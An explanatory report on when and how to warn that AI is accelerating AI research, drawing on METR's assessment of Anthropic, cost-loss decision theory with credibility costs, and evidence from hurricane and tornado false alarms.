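# False alarms, missed warnings and credibility in warning about AI acceleration

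## What an AI acceleration warning is and how it can be wrong

AI acceleration is a lasting increase in the pace of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research and development. An AI acceleration warning is a statement to the public, a government or other companies that such an increase has begun, or probably will begin within a stated period. People who study AI risk care about the pace because faster progress leaves less time to check a new model before companies use it to develop its successor. A few companies hold much of the best evidence about the pace, and outsiders cannot examine it.

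In this report, a "holder" is a person or body that has non-public evidence of AI acceleration and must decide whether to warn others. A holder who warns before the evidence is conclusive may turn out to be wrong and be taken less seriously next time. But conclusive evidence may come too late for anyone to use.

### A bend in a graph

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave them figures on training and computing power, shared test results for unreleased models, and let them interview its staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The material included an index that combines the models' scores on many standard tests. The index climbs about twice as fast after about October 2025 as it did before.

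That bend may be a trend, with AI systems now doing enough of the research that the wait for each new model keeps getting shorter. Or it may be mostly an artefact of one unusual model. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord argued for something like the second reading after METR published. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.) Mythos, one of the Claude models, came out of a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. On this reading, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before once the jump is accounted for. An evaluator will struggle to tell a jump from a steeper slope until the company has scored several later models. METR had scores for three internal models stronger than anything the public had seen, but its picture of what might slow progress down still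 changed several times during the work.

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best guess was that the pace had doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence, according to METR, had "multiple plausible interpretations". Readers therefore had to take a good part of the case for METR's conclusion on trust. When evidence is private, an audience often has little to go on besides the credibility of whoever holds it.

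### Who has the evidence

AI laboratories hold most of the evidence about AI acceleration. Public tests can show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up the work of the people building the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point in calling for direct evidence from within companies. Public tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Laboratories can also use internal evidence. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic drew on its own tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

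Evidence of acceleration can be hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The rise might reflect explosive progress, but a share above a cut-off can also jump when ability has improved only slightly, if a lot of work was just below the cut-off. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

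Outside the companies, METR is the clearest example of a holder. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Another is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government and can tell a minister as well as the public. There may soon be more holders, because Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

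Someone with evidence of AI acceleration may withhold it for reasons other than doubt. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a safety argument for saying less, and it has some merit. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude from silence that there is nothing to report.

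### What the warning claims

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions of Anthropic's written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the doubling must be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

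A full warning of AI acceleration claims that progress is speeding up, that AI is the cause, and that the faster pace will last. Any of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. For example, the pace may double because a company hired many more people or found a large new source of data, rather than because of AI. Or AI may double the pace, but it may fall back within the year.

A warning about AI acceleration is not by itself a claim that a catastrophe is near. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the same models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An audience that takes "acceleration" to mean "disaster" will count a year without a catastrophe as a false alarm, even if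 the person who gave the warning never predicted one.

### Four outcomes, and some that fit badly

The usual way to sort warnings comes from signal detection theory. David Green and John Swets developed the theory in the 1960s to describe how people respond to signals under uncertainty, as the magazine Nautilus explains. A warning is correct if the event follows within the stated period, and a false alarm if it does not. An event without a warning is a miss, and silence before an uneventful period is correct silence.

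This works well enough for a dam, which has either burst or not, but the pace of research is a quantity, so somebody has to set a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The statement was true, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report as a whole "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". On those numbers, whether Anthropic was right not to give a warning in August or missed one depends on a difference of 0.03. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in an early November filing for its planned stock listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez describes a later filing in which the company wrote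 that it had crossed it.

The phrase "false alarm" also gets used for warnings that went wrong in some milder way, or have not gone wrong at all.

- **Early.** A holder warns in January that the pace will double by June, and it doubles in September. By the definition this is a false alarm, and the definition needs the deadline, since without one no warning could ever fail. But the threat was real, and anyone who stopped preparing in July drew the wrong lesson.
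- **Exaggerated.** The holder warns of a doubling and the true figure is 1.4. The doubling did not come. A substantial speed-up did, and people who prepared for one were not fooled.
- **Not yet settled.** The period is still running, or the evidence cannot decide the matter. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 has Anthropic's line at 2 well inside it, and a year of data cannot show that a rise will last.

Then there is the warning that was false and also perfectly sound. If a holder gives a 30% chance of acceleration within a year and nothing happens, that is a false alarm, and seven in ten such warnings ought to end that way. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance, which was not a mistake just because the house never burned. (Some warnings, besides, only look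 false because people acted on them in time.)

### Why a good indicator gives mostly false alarms

Two measures of false alarms have nearly the same name. The false alarm *ratio* is the share of warnings that prove false. The false alarm *rate* is the share of uneventful periods in which a warning is given. Even specialists confuse them. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a correction by a group of weather researchers whose earlier paper had used the wrong one. It reports that of 26 articles that used the terms in the American Meteorological Society's journals between 2001 and 2007, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

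The two numbers can be very different for the same indicator. Suppose an event happens in 20 of 1,000 months. That 2% is the base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable periods, before anyone looks at new evidence. Suppose also that the indicator catches 90% of events and fires in 5% of uneventful months, and that the holder warns whenever it fires. The indicator then catches 18 of the 20 events and fires in 49 of the 980 months without one.

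| | Event | No event | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 correct warnings | 49 false alarms | 67 |
| Silence | 2 misses | 931 correct silences | 933 |
| All months | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. The false alarm ratio is 49 out of 67, or 73%. Nearly three warnings in four are false, and nothing is wrong with the indicator. It errs in only a small share of quiet months, but there are so many quiet months that the errors outnumber the events. (American tornado forecasters live with about the same figure: roughly three-quarters of National Weather Service tornado warnings prove false, according to Nautilus.)

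A warning in this example is still very useful. It raises the estimated probability of the event from 2% to 27%, while the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.2%. The mistake is to take a 5% false alarm rate to mean that a warning is 95% likely to be right.

The ratio also depends on the base rate, even if the indicator stays the same. If the event happened in 20% of months, there would be 180 correct warnings and 40 false ones, so 18% of warnings would be false. With a base rate of 0.5%, 92% would be false. A holder can lower the ratio by demanding stronger evidence, but will then miss more events. Suppose a stricter indicator fires in 1% of quiet months but catches only 60% of events. At the original 2% base rate, about 45% of warnings are then false, and the number of missed events rises from 2 to 8.

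### What false alarms do to the next warning

In Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, the sirens that warn of an upstream dam failure went off falsely eight times in four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove up to the evacuation site each time, and that he found "nobody's coming up". This is the cry-wolf effect, a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. A related problem is alarm fatigue, a slower or absent response by people exposed to many alarms, most of which need no action, as happens to nurses in intensive care. It results from the number of alarms, and can set in even when nobody has judged the source unreliable. Credibility cost is the value lost because an audience responds less to later warnings, whatever the reason. Researchers who study storms have found evidence both for and against the idea that false alarms reliably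 weaken later responses.

### Where AI differs from storms

Three differences make AI acceleration harder to warn about than a storm. The first is that there are no past AI accelerations to count. Tornado forecasters can look up how often tornadoes follow conditions like today's, but the 2% base rate in the table has no counterpart for AI acceleration. A holder who cannot choose between base rates of 0.5% and 20% cannot tell whether its false alarm ratio would be 92% or 18%.

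Warnings will also be few. American authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to phones in the first decade of that system, by Nautilus's count, while a holder of evidence about AI might issue two or three warnings ever. One such holder is therefore unlikely to cause alarm fatigue, but a record that short is almost no evidence of the holder's judgement. If a holder issues three independent warnings and correctly gives each a 30% chance of proving true, there is about a one in three chance that all three prove false. The holder would then look like someone who raises false alarms, despite having judged the odds correctly.

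The last difference is that a warning about AI acceleration reaches not only the public, as a siren does, but also a small group of specialists who will read the argument and remember who made it. Rodriguez reports that after METR published, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the public data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but came away convinced. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, announced that he had been seriously wrong about how much speed-up to expect this year. Such specialists can judge a warning by its reasons long before events show whether it was right, which should protect someone who warned carefully but turned out to be wrong. That protection depends on the specialists seeing the reasons, and in METR's case Anthropic had removed most of the important ones.

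## How probable the threat must be before a warning is worth its cost

People or organizations with evidence about AI acceleration will rarely be certain, so they must decide how probable a threat must be to justify a warning. The standard method in meteorology is the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of protecting against a threat with the loss that protection would prevent. The rule leaves out the risk of losing credibility, which often makes people hesitate to warn. Including that risk changes the required probability considerably.

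### The cost-loss rule

Suppose someone has planned an outdoor event for Saturday and must decide whether to cancel. Cancelling costs C whatever the weather does. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and L in bad weather. If the probability of bad weather is p, going ahead costs pL on average, so the organiser should cancel when pL is greater than C:

p > C / L

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) derive the rule from this example in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*. They assume that the forecaster is well calibrated, so that bad weather follows about 30% of the forecasts that give it a 30% chance. L must also be a loss that acting would prevent, so if nobody can do anything useful with a warning, no probability justifies the cost.

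In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assign dollar values to the losses in Aesop's fable. Responding to a warning costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf attack costs $600, because the wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of the two costs is 0.1, so the boy should have cried "Wolf!" whenever he thought the chance of one was above 10%, and as many as nine in ten of his warnings could then have been false. The villagers stopped believing him when about two in three were false.

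Real cost-loss ratios are often just as low. For severe weather, *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, treats ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as more typical and focuses on them. So under the plain rule, people should often act against threats that probably will not happen.

### Adding credibility

The event organiser decides for himself. A holder of evidence about AI has to persuade other people to act, and they will remember how the last warning turned out. So the calculation needs a few more quantities, all in the same units:

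- p is the probability that the threat is real, and r is the chance that the audience acts on a warning.
- B is the loss averted if the threat is real and the audience acts, and C is the cost of acting.
- K is the credibility lost by a false alarm, and M is the credibility lost by a miss.

| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | r(B − C) | −rC − K |
| Stay silent | −M | 0 |

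On average a warning is worth prB − rC − (1 − p)K, and silence is worth −pM. The warning threshold is the probability at which the two are equal. The holder should warn when

p > (rC + K) / (rB + M + K)

The table below uses invented numbers, with B = 100 and C = 5. The last column gives the number of false alarms per correct warning at which warning breaks even.

| r | K | M | Threshold | False alarms per correct warning |
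|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 13.6% | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 20.8% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 12.5% | 7 |

The top row, with no credibility at stake, applies the cost-loss rule. Its threshold would still be 5% if only half the audience responded, because the benefit and the cost would both halve. Roulston and Smith get the same result for a fixed rate of compliance. When K is above zero, a less responsive audience raises the threshold, because the holder risks the same credibility for less benefit.

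The bottom row shows what happens when silence can also damage credibility. A holder who treats silence as safe is in effect setting M to zero, which seems wrong for a laboratory whose internal evidence may come out later. METR's public judgement that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration is the kind of damage M represents.

K is harder to estimate. It matters only because of later warnings, so one way to estimate it is to count them. Suppose the holder expects to give four more warnings. Each would be worth 25 if everyone acted on it (a 30% chance of averting 100, minus the cost of 5). If a false alarm today lowers the chance of a response to each of them by 10 percentage points, then K is 4 × 0.1 × 25, or 10. If the holder expects to give only one more warning, K is 2.5 and the threshold in the second row drops from 13.6% to 7.3%. A holder giving its last warning has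 no credibility of its own to protect, but a false alarm may still damage other people's, because an audience that doesn't distinguish between AI evaluators will also trust the next one less.

The 10 percentage points are a guess and may be too many for a single false alarm. Mackie writes that response usually does not fall after a false alarm if the public understands why it happened. Economists who study weather forecasts have started to include lost trust explicitly. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, a World Bank study by Leonardo Olivetti and colleagues, adds two penalties to the cost-loss model, one for repeated false alarms and one for losses that build on each other. Its estimates of a forecast's value depend heavily on assumptions about how losses compound.

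The holder may also incur K for a correct warning that looks false because people acted on it in time. If this happened every time, the threshold in the second row of the table would rise only from 13.6% to 15%, so the risk of being wrongly blamed for a false alarm is not much of a reason to stay silent.

### When the policy itself changes the response

K represents lost credibility as a fixed amount per false alarm. Roulston and Smith instead suppose that the audience's response depends on the forecaster's general policy, so that people who receive warnings at low probabilities learn to ignore most of them.

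In Roulston and Smith's simplest case, forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the share of people who respond to warnings equals the probability threshold for issuing them. A forecaster with a 10% threshold warns of 99% of events, but only 10% of people respond, so people protect themselves against about 10% of events. With a 90% threshold, 90% of people respond, but the forecaster warns of only 19% of events, so people protect themselves against about 17%. When protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold is 58%, and people protect themselves against about 38% of events. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to the 60% threshold that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, used for its early warnings, which looks far too high under the plain cost-loss rule.

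The 58% threshold depends heavily on how well the audience tolerates false alarms. In a second version, Roulston and Smith assume people are somewhat more forgiving. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the best threshold is then about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts average costs by more than half. But if high-probability forecasts are rare and people ignore nearly everything short of certainty, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because hardly anyone would have responded anyway.

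Neither number should be carried over to AI, because Roulston and Smith chose their response curves for convenience and say that the real relationship is poorly understood. Their forecaster also warns often enough for the audience to learn the policy, while a holder who warns two or three times in total does not. The direction of the result does carry over. If low-probability warnings reduce the response to later ones, the threshold should be higher than C / B.

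A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by publishing the probability and letting each user apply their own cost-loss ratio. However, Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people made better decisions with numerical risks than with a single best guess, but still didn't get the full benefit.

### Whose losses count

The formula should count losses to everyone the warning affects. A holder can easily count its own embarrassment instead, which may give a very different answer.

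Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, worked out when to warn of heavy rain in Devon, using the same forecasts with two hypothetical tables of losses. In the first, a member of the public loses 25 by preparing for a red warning (the highest of four levels), whatever the weather, and 100 if heavy rain arrives with no warning. In the second, a forecaster who worries about looking foolish also loses 100 for missing heavy rain completely, but loses 70 for issuing a red warning before a nearly dry day.

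The best policy under the public's losses was to issue a red warning for the three highest of eight forecast categories, while the best policy under the forecaster's losses was never to issue one. Economou and colleagues also ran the Met Office's first-guess tool on the data. Its warnings were much like those of the policy based on the forecaster's losses, with one red warning in the whole winter of 2013–14.

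An AI laboratory has a further conflict of interest, because if a warning leads to a pause in training, the laboratory bears much of the cost C while most of the benefit B goes to other people. It could apply the formula correctly to its own costs and benefits and still stay silent when the public would want to be warned.

### Asking for less

A warning usually comes with a request, and the threshold depends on the request as well as the threat. With the same invented values (B = 100, r = 1, K = 10 and M = 0), if the holder asks another body to verify its evidence, the cost of acting might be 1, which gives a threshold of 10%. If the holder asks a company to halt training, the cost might be 30, which raises the threshold to 36.4%.

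The real gap is probably wider. Companies are less likely to agree to a halt than to a check, and if the chance that they agree to a halt is only 20%, the threshold for asking rises to 53.3%. Asking for a check loses less credibility if the check finds nothing, so K might be 2 instead of 10. A check also prevents less harm, because somebody still has to act on the result, so B might be 60. The threshold for "verify this" is then 4.8%. On these numbers, a holder who thinks there is a 20% chance of acceleration should ask for verification right away, but not yet for a halt.

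Even a small request is not always worth making, because its threshold is low only if someone will act on the result of the check. Suppose nobody will do much with the result, so that B is 10, and a false alarm still reduces credibility by 10. The threshold is then 55%, higher than for the halt.

### Waiting for another test

The holder can also wait for better evidence. In Jewson and colleagues' extension of the cost-loss rule, the organiser of Saturday's event can cancel on Thursday, or wait for Friday's more accurate forecast and pay more if he cancels then. His decision on Thursday depends on how likely Friday's forecast is to be bad enough to make him cancel, and how likely bad weather is if he does not. If cancelling costs the same on both days, he should always wait, so any case for cancelling on Thursday depends on the extra cost of delay.

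For AI acceleration, a delay mostly costs time in which people could have done something, so B shrinks. Suppose p = 20%, r = 1, K = 10 and M = 0, again with B = 100 and C = 5. A warning now is worth

0.2 × 100 − 5 − 0.8 × 10 = 7

Now suppose that the holder can run a further test that detects a real acceleration 90% of the time and gives a false positive 10% of the time. By the time the result is in, B has fallen to 80. There is an 18% chance that the threat is real and the test finds it, and an 8% chance that the test is positive when there is no threat. The holder warns only after a positive result, which happens 26% of the time. Waiting is worth

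0.18 × 80 − 0.26 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 12.3

So waiting is better because the test spares the holder most of the false alarms, even though the delay loses a fifth of the benefit and the test will miss one real acceleration in ten. Warning now is better only if the delay cuts B below about 51, roughly half its original value.

That result depends on having a very good test. If the test detects 60% of real accelerations and gives a false positive 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 5.4, so the holder should warn at once. Much of the evidence about AI acceleration is probably closer to this weaker test than to the very good one. Weather forecasters can look up how much a forecast usually improves from one day to the next. A holder of evidence about AI has no such record, and waiting for more data will always sound reasonable.

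The calculation also shows when to stop waiting. After a positive result on the good test, the probability is 69% and a warning is worth about 47. Waiting for a second, equally good independent test while B fell again, from 80 to 64, would be worth about 36. The holder should therefore wait for the first test but, if it is positive, warn without waiting for another.

While waiting, the holder can still ask someone in confidence to verify the evidence. This request may be how the holder gets the further test, and it is justified at a much lower probability of the threat than a public warning is.

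### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI risk, argues that people are far too afraid of crying wolf. She starts from the asymmetry in the cost-loss rule. If a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one real attack. Warnings are mostly about very bad events, so they are worth giving even when the event is unlikely, and most good warnings will therefore prove false.

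She adds that the boy in the fable was lying, but people now say "crying wolf" about anyone who openly worried about something that turned out fine. She thinks this makes people with real concerns about AI keep quiet until they are sure. The short story *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* makes a similar point about villagers who hear a 5% chance of a wolf as a claim that there is one.

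The arithmetic is right if false alarms cost no credibility. With B = 100, C = 1, r = 1 and M = 0, the number of false alarms worth accepting for each correct warning is

99 / (1 + K)

When K is zero, this number is 99. If the credibility lost with each false alarm is only as bad as one wasted trip up the hill (K = 1), it falls to about 50, and with K = 10 it falls to 9. The argument is therefore very sensitive to lost credibility, which it leaves out.

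How probable the threat must be also depends on who responds. If the wolf gets through, the shepherd may lose a hundred times the cost of a response, while his neighbours, who own fewer of the sheep, might lose only ten times that cost. They should stop coming once fewer than one warning in ten is real, even if the warnings still make sense for the shepherd.

Still, nine false alarms for every correct warning is a false alarm ratio of 90%, and very few laboratories would be comfortable with that record. So Grace's main conclusion, that a careful holder should expect to be wrong more often than right, remains true even when K is fairly large. She recommends keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them properly, instead of mocking each danger that fails to appear. If audiences did that, K would fall and the acceptable number of false alarms per correct warning would rise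 back towards 99. But a holder deciding today has to use the K its actual audience will impose, even if part of it comes from bad reasoning.

### When the loss is nearly unlimited

Some people think uncontrolled AI acceleration could end in human extinction. If B is nearly unlimited and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls almost to zero. The holder should then warn every day about any threat that is not strictly impossible. An audience would learn nothing from such warnings and soon stop listening.

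The error is the assumption that "everything else stays the same". If the stakes are enormous this time, they are presumably enormous next time too, and a false alarm makes the audience less likely to respond then. K therefore grows along with B. Suppose each false alarm loses a tenth as much as a successful warning would save, so that K = 0.1B. With r = 1 and M = 0, the threshold approaches 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, as B grows without limit. In that limit, the threshold depends on how much a false alarm weakens later warnings, and not on the size of the catastrophe.

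The cost of acting, C, may grow as well. If a careful laboratory halts and a less careful one takes the lead, the halt could raise the chance of a catastrophe. C is then a fraction of the same enormous loss, so it is not negligible. The threshold returns to near zero only when a false alarm would do little harm later and the requested action is safe. A holder's last chance to warn could meet both conditions if the requested action is harmless.

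A more sober reason to warn readily about extreme losses is that many people would accept a somewhat higher average loss in return for protection against the worst outcomes. The cost-loss rule minimises only the average. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) examined total monthly losses from a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as protecting against it. The average loss was lowest when the forecaster warned on 8% of the days without an event. To keep unusually bad months as mild as possible, the forecaster had to warn on 23% of those days. On the curve Stephenson used, the extra warnings raise the share of events caught from about 47% to 75%.

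Stephenson also found that for extremely rare events the two aims lead to very different warning rates. A forecaster who minimises the average loss must warn much less often than the events occur, because false alarms outweigh everything else and forecasts usually get worse as events become rarer. One who tries to limit the worst losses can warn about as often as events occur. This supports a lower threshold for threats as serious as AI acceleration might be, but not an arbitrarily low one, since Stephenson assumes that losses have a finite upper bound and his model leaves out credibility.

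### An agency that protects its reputation

So far the holder has only chosen whether to warn. It could also make the threat sound smaller or larger than its evidence suggests, to be in a better position next time. In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020) built a mathematical model of an agency with this temptation. They had in mind the World Health Organization, which has to alert governments to possible pandemics.

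In the model, harmful events recur. The agency privately receives early information about each one and sends a warning to a stakeholder who has no information of their own and must decide whether to take precautions. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate its information is. Each message therefore affects both what the stakeholder does today and how seriously they take the agency later. Alizamir and colleagues treat this as a game of Bayesian persuasion, in which the agency chooses a policy for turning information into messages and the stakeholder interprets each message knowing that policy.

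The best policy for the agency depends on its reputation:

- **Low reputation.** The agency downplays threats, and it downplays them more as its reputation improves.
- **Moderate reputation.** The agency discloses everything it knows.
- **High reputation.** The agency sometimes exaggerates threats, and it exaggerates them more as its reputation gets worse.

The least honest agencies are those with reputations just outside the middle range where agencies are honest. Downplaying increases as a low reputation rises towards that range, and exaggeration increases as a high one falls towards it. This is odd, because one might expect the most distortion from agencies that are hardly trusted at all or trusted completely. Presumably an agency that is close to being believed has more to lose from a visible mistake than one that nobody listens to, but that doesn't explain the exaggeration.

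Alizamir and colleagues offer the model as a possible explanation of some real false alarms and missed warnings. They also report testing whether the findings hold with imperfect early information, disasters that give no advance notice, and several kinds of receiver. A laboratory or evaluator has private but imperfect information, so in those respects the model fits AI acceleration reasonably well.

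Of the model's assumptions, recurrence fits AI acceleration least well. An agency in the model distorts its messages to protect its reputation for future warnings. It would not have this reason if the threat could happen only once and it would never warn about anything else. The start of AI acceleration may happen only once, but METR will assess other companies and the UK AI Security Institute also warns about cyberattacks, so a false alarm about acceleration could hurt them in that other work. Organisations like these are therefore still tempted to distort their messages, though less than the agency in the model.

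Specialists can also check a warning about AI acceleration against public data, which leaves less room to distort it than in the model, where the stakeholder knows nothing. But a reputation for accuracy can form only if people eventually find out what was true, and they may never agree on whether progress doubled. An agency in the model also wants to prevent disasters, and distorts its messages only to be more useful later. A laboratory that downplays acceleration might have the same motive or might be protecting its sales, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

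## Whether false storm warnings make people ignore the next one

The warning threshold depends heavily on how much one false alarm weakens the response to the next warning. Much of the evidence comes from people in areas prone to hurricanes and tornadoes. Researchers have found little or no cry-wolf effect after hurricanes that missed. The evidence on tornadoes conflicts, and one study links false alarms to extra deaths.

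### Bertha and Fran

In July 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Eight weeks later the governor gave an almost identical order for Hurricane Fran, which also struck North Carolina.

In *Crying Wolf*, Dow (1998) described a study that she and Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Fran. They and their assistants interviewed 128 residents in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large stores. Of these residents, 42% left for the first storm, Bertha, and 60% left for the second, Fran, with 76% making the same choice both times. If the first false alarm had put people off, fewer should have left for Fran.

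People who left gave several reasons, with the governor's order and media reports about equally important. Those who stayed mostly thought the storm probably wouldn't hit them hard, or that their home was safe. Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would leave for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 48% said it depended, and 21% said no. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed for both storms anyway, and only a few mentioned false alarms (one complaint was that "Government leaders cried wolf too often"). Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role.

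Fran was the stronger storm, though, so more people would probably have left for it anyway, and the increase could hide a cry-wolf effect. Comparing South Carolina with North Carolina, where Bertha struck, is a better test. *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker, 1997) reports telephone interviews with 815 residents of the two states, which make this comparison possible.

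| | South Carolina (Bertha missed) | North Carolina (Bertha struck) |
|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Left for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, among those who left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, among those who stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |

If false alarms discourage people, the South Carolinians who left for Bertha should have been more reluctant to leave again than the North Carolinians. The gap is only two percentage points, which could easily be chance, but a true gap of about eight points is also possible because the sample included only about 126 South Carolinians who left for Bertha. The comparison is also imperfect because people who sat through Bertha in North Carolina may have drawn their own lessons, including that their house could withstand a hurricane. Still, a large cry-wolf effect would be hard to reconcile with these numbers. Among South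 Carolinians who understood that officials had ordered them to leave, the share who left rose from 56% for Bertha to 70% for Fran.

But only about 6–8% of the people Dow interviewed named the governor's office as the most reliable source of information, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel. Of those who said their next evacuation decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. Dow describes a significant loss of credibility for officials, but she interviewed people only after both storms had missed, so she couldn't show that the false alarms caused it. Even so, people can apparently doubt the officials who warn them and still evacuate, if they have another source to check.

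### Elena, and the drownings in Sandy

In 1985, officials evacuated the same stretch of the Gulf Coast twice in four days because of Hurricane Elena. According to the National Research Council's *Hurricane Elena, Gulf Coast* (1991), officials from Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle told people to leave as the storm approached, sent many of them home when it turned east, and ordered them out again that Sunday when it turned back. Elena came ashore near Biloxi, Mississippi, the next day. Telephone surveys in Panama City and Panama City Beach found that response did not fall between the two evacuations, or in a third that November for Hurricane Kate.

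The National Research Council considered the cry-wolf problem "usually overrated as it applies to hurricanes". It reported that in surveys after false alarms, 80 to 90% of people who had left said they would do the same again. But the evidence from Elena has the same weakness as the evidence from Fran. Elena's peak winds rose from 100 to 125 miles per hour before it struck, and the second set of evacuation orders was more urgent than the first. The surveys show that people will leave again when the danger has grown, but they don't quite show that the first false alarm did no harm.

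People usually cite Hurricane Sandy in 2012 as the case on the other side. Nearly half of the drownings happened in flooded homes under mandatory evacuation orders, according to Scientific American's *Conundrum*. New York had evacuated low-lying districts for Hurricane Irene the year before, but Irene did less damage there than people had feared, and there are stories of families who left for Irene and stayed for Sandy. Some of those stories are probably true, but a count of deaths cannot show how many people stayed because of Irene. Ann Bostrom, who led a National Academies study of weather warnings, gave Congress other explanations. Many people still don't expect the danger from storm surge, and their decisions depend on what they can afford and what their neighbours do.

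### What people learn from a near miss

People who go through the same false alarm may draw opposite conclusions from it. Robin Dillon and her colleagues study near misses, in which someone had good reason to expect a disaster and escaped by chance. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes two ways of understanding a near miss. When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, some residents will conclude that the city came through fine, which Dillon calls a resilient near miss, while others will conclude that it was nearly destroyed, which she calls a vulnerable near miss. People who take the first view are less likely than others to prepare for the next storm, but information about the harm that almost happened makes them more likely to prepare.

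One reason surveys find so little effect on average may be that a false alarm makes some people more careful and others less, so the two responses partly cancel out.

Dillon also thinks that near misses mainly change how dangerous an event feels, rather than how likely people think it is. If so, a forecaster who counters complacency by repeating the odds is addressing the wrong belief. Someone may accept that there is a 30% chance of another hurricane and still stay at home because the last one did them little harm.

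### Why early warnings are more often false

Hurricane forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they are made. At the time of Hurricane Elena, the average error in a storm's predicted position was about 120 miles one day ahead and more than 250 miles two days ahead, according to the National Research Council. The earlier officials have to decide, the longer the stretch of coast the storm might hit. It will come ashore in only one place, so most towns warned early will get a false alarm.

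When forecasters expected the eye of Hurricane Elena to reach Pensacola in just over 24 hours, they gave the city only a 30% chance of hurricane conditions. Seven in ten evacuations ordered at that probability would be false alarms.

Officials often can't wait for a better forecast, because evacuation is slow. Studies had estimated that parts of Pinellas County, next to Tampa, needed 20 to 26 hours to evacuate safely. At 6 p.m. one evening, the forecast for Hurricane Elena put landfall more than 36 hours away and gave Tampa a 12% chance of hurricane conditions. The county waited until 11 p.m., when a new forecast put landfall only 18 hours away, and then ordered people out. By the studies' estimates, the order came too late. It was also a false alarm, because Elena stalled offshore and turned west. To leave enough time, the county would have had to order the evacuation when the chance of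 hurricane conditions was only about 12%.

The same applies to any slow precaution. A government that needs a year to set up inspections of AI laboratories has to start while the evidence of acceleration is still weak, so its preparations will often turn out to be unnecessary.

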